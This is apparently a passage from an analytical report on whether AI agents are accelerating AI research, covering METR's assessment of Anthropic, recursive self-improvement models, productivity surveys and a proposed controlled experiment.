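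The 50% horizons are closer to the data and suggest a more constant lag. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents had about the same horizon on real tasks as GPT-5, released 14 months earlier in August 2025, had on METR's original suite. Their March horizon was between those of o1, from December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the lag was about the same then. The comparison is rough, and changes in what researchers delegated could have made the agents' progress look faster or slower than it was. But it gives no sign that the gap at 50% success is widening quickly.

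Naam may well be right about 80% success. If agents keep getting better at long tasks while a fixed share of requests fails because of unclear instructions or broken tools, the 50% horizon will grow much faster than the 80% horizon. Better models would then need clearer instructions and working tools before anyone could rely on them. This would also fit Rabanser and colleagues' finding that accuracy has risen much faster than consistency.

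OpenAI could resolve much of this with records it probably already has. Monthly success rates for tasks of 5, 15 and 30 minutes would show which curve is right. To account for delegation, it could save a random sample of real requests from one month, along with the code and files as they were then, and give the same requests to each new model. Researchers who knew the work would grade all the results, including the uncertain cases, without knowing which model had produced them. METR's contractors could attempt some of the same tasks, which would show how OpenAI's hours compare with METR's.

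No one can say whether OpenAI is typical until other developers publish similar records. Google has released data for only one period, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data of this quality. Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August, counts tasks that Claude mostly completed under human supervision. It also weights them by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, as The Rundown AI points out, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates.

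## Whether AI-assisted research will sustain the trend

Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude. If agents speed up the search for better training methods, scores can keep rising even as each extra unit of computation or data yields less. That could prevent the slowdown Ord expects because developers are running out of cheap ways to add computation.

### How the loop works

Suppose an agent proposes a change to a training recipe, writes the code and tests it on a small model. The changed recipe reaches the old score with 10% less computation, so the developer adopts it. After twenty such changes, the same score takes about an eighth of the original computation. The developer can use the saved computation to train a stronger model, which is then better at finding the next change.

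By Epoch AI's figures, added training compute provides a fivefold gain each year, and better methods provide the equivalent of a further tenfold gain. At those rates, an improvement in scores that requires the equivalent of ten times today's compute would take 7 months, compared with 17 months from added compute alone. If methods improved 2.7 times as fast, it would take three and a half months.

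The easiest improvements go first, though, so the search also gets harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop could sustain itself. They define efficiency by how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and add up two effects:

strength of the loop = s + c × r

A 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of further discovery by s% without any help from AI. It also makes models c% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by r%. If the developer adds no researchers or chips, progress keeps accelerating when the total, s + cr, is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

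Suppose the yearly gain in efficiency is proportional to efficiency raised to the power s, and s = 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the yearly gain becomes 1.41 times as large, but the base has also doubled, so percentage growth falls to 71% of its old rate. If AI's help adds 0.3 to the exponent, percentage growth falls only to 87% of its old rate. If it adds 0.7, percentage growth rises to 115% of its old rate.

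Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop passes the threshold when each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using the gains that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. If the index rises 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would double research productivity every 7 months, while the threshold requires a doubling about every 4 months. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and consider r, the effect of better models on discovery, the most uncertain part.

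This threshold is stricter than the benchmark trend requires, because it applies to a developer with a fixed number of staff and chips. Developers are still adding both, so a loop with a strength of 0.8 could keep scores rising at today's pace as long as spending grows fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop might improve only narrow abilities, such as optimising training code, while broader economically useful ones lag behind.

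### What agents don't supply

Agents need chips to test their ideas. If they produce ten times as many ideas and the developer has the same hardware, each idea gets a tenth of the computation. Researchers then have to run smaller experiments, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to study how far researchers' labour can replace research compute. Their data end in 2024, before agents could do much research, so the study can't show how far today's agents could get with fewer experiments.

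Running the agents also takes computation. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October 2026, at customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. The October rate comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users used around $23,000 a day.

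People still choose most research directions, and OpenAI's researchers trust their own judgement over their agents'. Agents can partly make up for weak judgement by trying more ideas. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, quotes an Anthropic researcher who saw promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." But each extra attempt uses scarce chips.

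### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, including scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents and past gains in efficiency.

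METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a ratio of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

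Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, so without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. Most of the METR staff on the project came to think that the pace of progress had about doubled, but they still disagreed among themselves.

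METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress. Anthropic has certainly used more compute each year, but steady growth would produce steady progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had the company's records of compute for each kind of training, and a large enough change would be hard to miss in them. At Epoch AI's rates, hardware and better methods together are equivalent to a 50-fold increase in computation each year. Doubling that pace would mean a 2,500-fold increase, and to achieve this through hardware alone, hardware would have to grow 250-fold in a year instead of fivefold.

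The argument that AI sustained the acceleration rests partly on ruling out other causes. Rodriguez says a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it lasted. She adds that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. However, METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, which weakens the timing as evidence for AI's role.

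Outsiders can't check the rest of the argument. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. The Indian Express reports that METR says the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

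Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The reason is plausible, but it also means the strongest evidence for the loop is the least likely to become public. In METR's favour, it had not expected to find a large acceleration.

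### Other explanations

Toby Ord reads the scores differently, because Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that after allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress only 1.4 times as fast, or about 21 points a year on Anthropic's index. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because a developer's total compute can grow steadily while it trains a much larger model only every couple of years. A trend line that starts shortly before such a model will look too steep.

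dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with Claude's help and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well, provided that the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the old one. So a jump probably explains some of the change but not all of it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that escaped redaction.

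Naam points out that Anthropic was largely catching up. A company that trails its rivals can improve quickly by adopting methods they have already found, but it can't keep doing so once it leads. METR's own comparison partly supports him, since the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If Naam is right, Anthropic's progress should slow over the next year, now that it has caught up.

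OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. For each day a researcher works, agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days, up from half a day. Yet OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen by only 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for all leading models. Even allowing for the different periods and models, OpenAI's rate is far from double Epoch AI's.

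OpenAI's pretraining results look more like an acceleration. In late November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the recent improvement is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

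Imas and Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to growing inputs, and some critics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* observe that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding addresses this only for training compute. Developers also spend money on staff, data, experiments and the agents themselves. Spending on agents counts as both a growing input and AI assistance, as when a company gives every researcher $600,000 of agent time a year.

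| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Ord, after a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's rate compared with Epoch AI's | 1.17 |

Every estimate is above 1, so progress has probably sped up, but the public figures fit a speedup factor of 1.4 about as well as a factor of 2. The evidence that AI is the main cause is even weaker, because it depends mostly on information that METR saw but couldn't publish.

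### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a 12-fold gain for each person is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because doubling the company's output would require individual gains close to that size.

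| To double overall progress | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Better methods, if training compute grows no faster than before | 2.5 to 3 times |
| Researchers' labour, if experiment compute also grows no faster | 4 to 9 times |
| Researchers' labour after months of using up the easy ideas | about 10 times |

The first row follows from the fact that better methods supply only part of progress. With Epoch AI's rates they supply about 59%, so they have to arrive 2.7 times as fast to double the total. For the second row, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that discovery depends on the square root of each. The labour speed-up must then be the square of the speed-up in methods, and 2.7 squared is about 7. (Her range starts at 4 because she allows for a smaller acceleration, or one that AI only partly caused.)

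Her 10 is close to the staff's 12, but it depends on how much labour matters relative to experiments. If labour mattered twice as much, the second step would need a speed-up of only 4.4, and if it mattered half as much, nearly 20. Infobae reports that METR considers the Slack polls behind the 12 very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people judge such gains badly.

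Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that this implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful for code written by agents. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

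OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. In Cotra's model, that makes the discovery of methods 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.17 times as fast. The ratio between OpenAI's 16.4 points a year and Epoch AI's 14 is also 1.17. The exact match is luck, given how rough both numbers are, but they suggest a similar, modest effect. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, uses similar steps to estimate that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

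Anthropic may have better internal models than OpenAI had, or its staff may be more optimistic. The difference matters for the benchmark trend. If the growth of other inputs slows enough to halve the pace, as Ord expects, agents' help would have to double it to keep horizons growing as they do now. An effect like the one METR infers could plausibly grow that much, but an effect of 1.17 would have to grow far more.

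### Taking the agents away

An experiment inside one company could separate AI's contribution from that of money and staff. For several months, the company would randomly assign similar research teams to four groups, all with the same number of people and the same chips for experiments:

| Group | Agents | Extra budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The newest | None |
| 2 | A year old | None |
| 3 | None | None |
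| 4 | None | What group 1 spends on agents, to use on staff or experiments |

The groups would not share their discoveries. At the end, the company would train a model with each group's methods and measure how much computation those methods save in reaching the same score on unseen tasks. The Decoder's account of METR's expenditure horizon shows how to express wages, chips and agents' running costs in one currency, so that the groups' budgets can be compared.

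If METR is right about Anthropic, group 1 should find savings about twice as fast as group 3. If the OpenAI survey is a better guide, group 1 should be about 1.3 times as fast. If group 4 kept up with group 1, money would explain the gain as well as AI does. The gap between groups 1 and 2 would show how much an extra year of model progress adds to the search, the link Cunningham and colleagues know least about.

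Researchers would resent losing their agents, and a company competing with others would not want to slow half its teams. It would be easier for companies to publish some of the figures that Cunningham and colleagues want: how fast efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances came from AI. These figures would let outsiders test METR's 80% figure without learning how any of the advances work.
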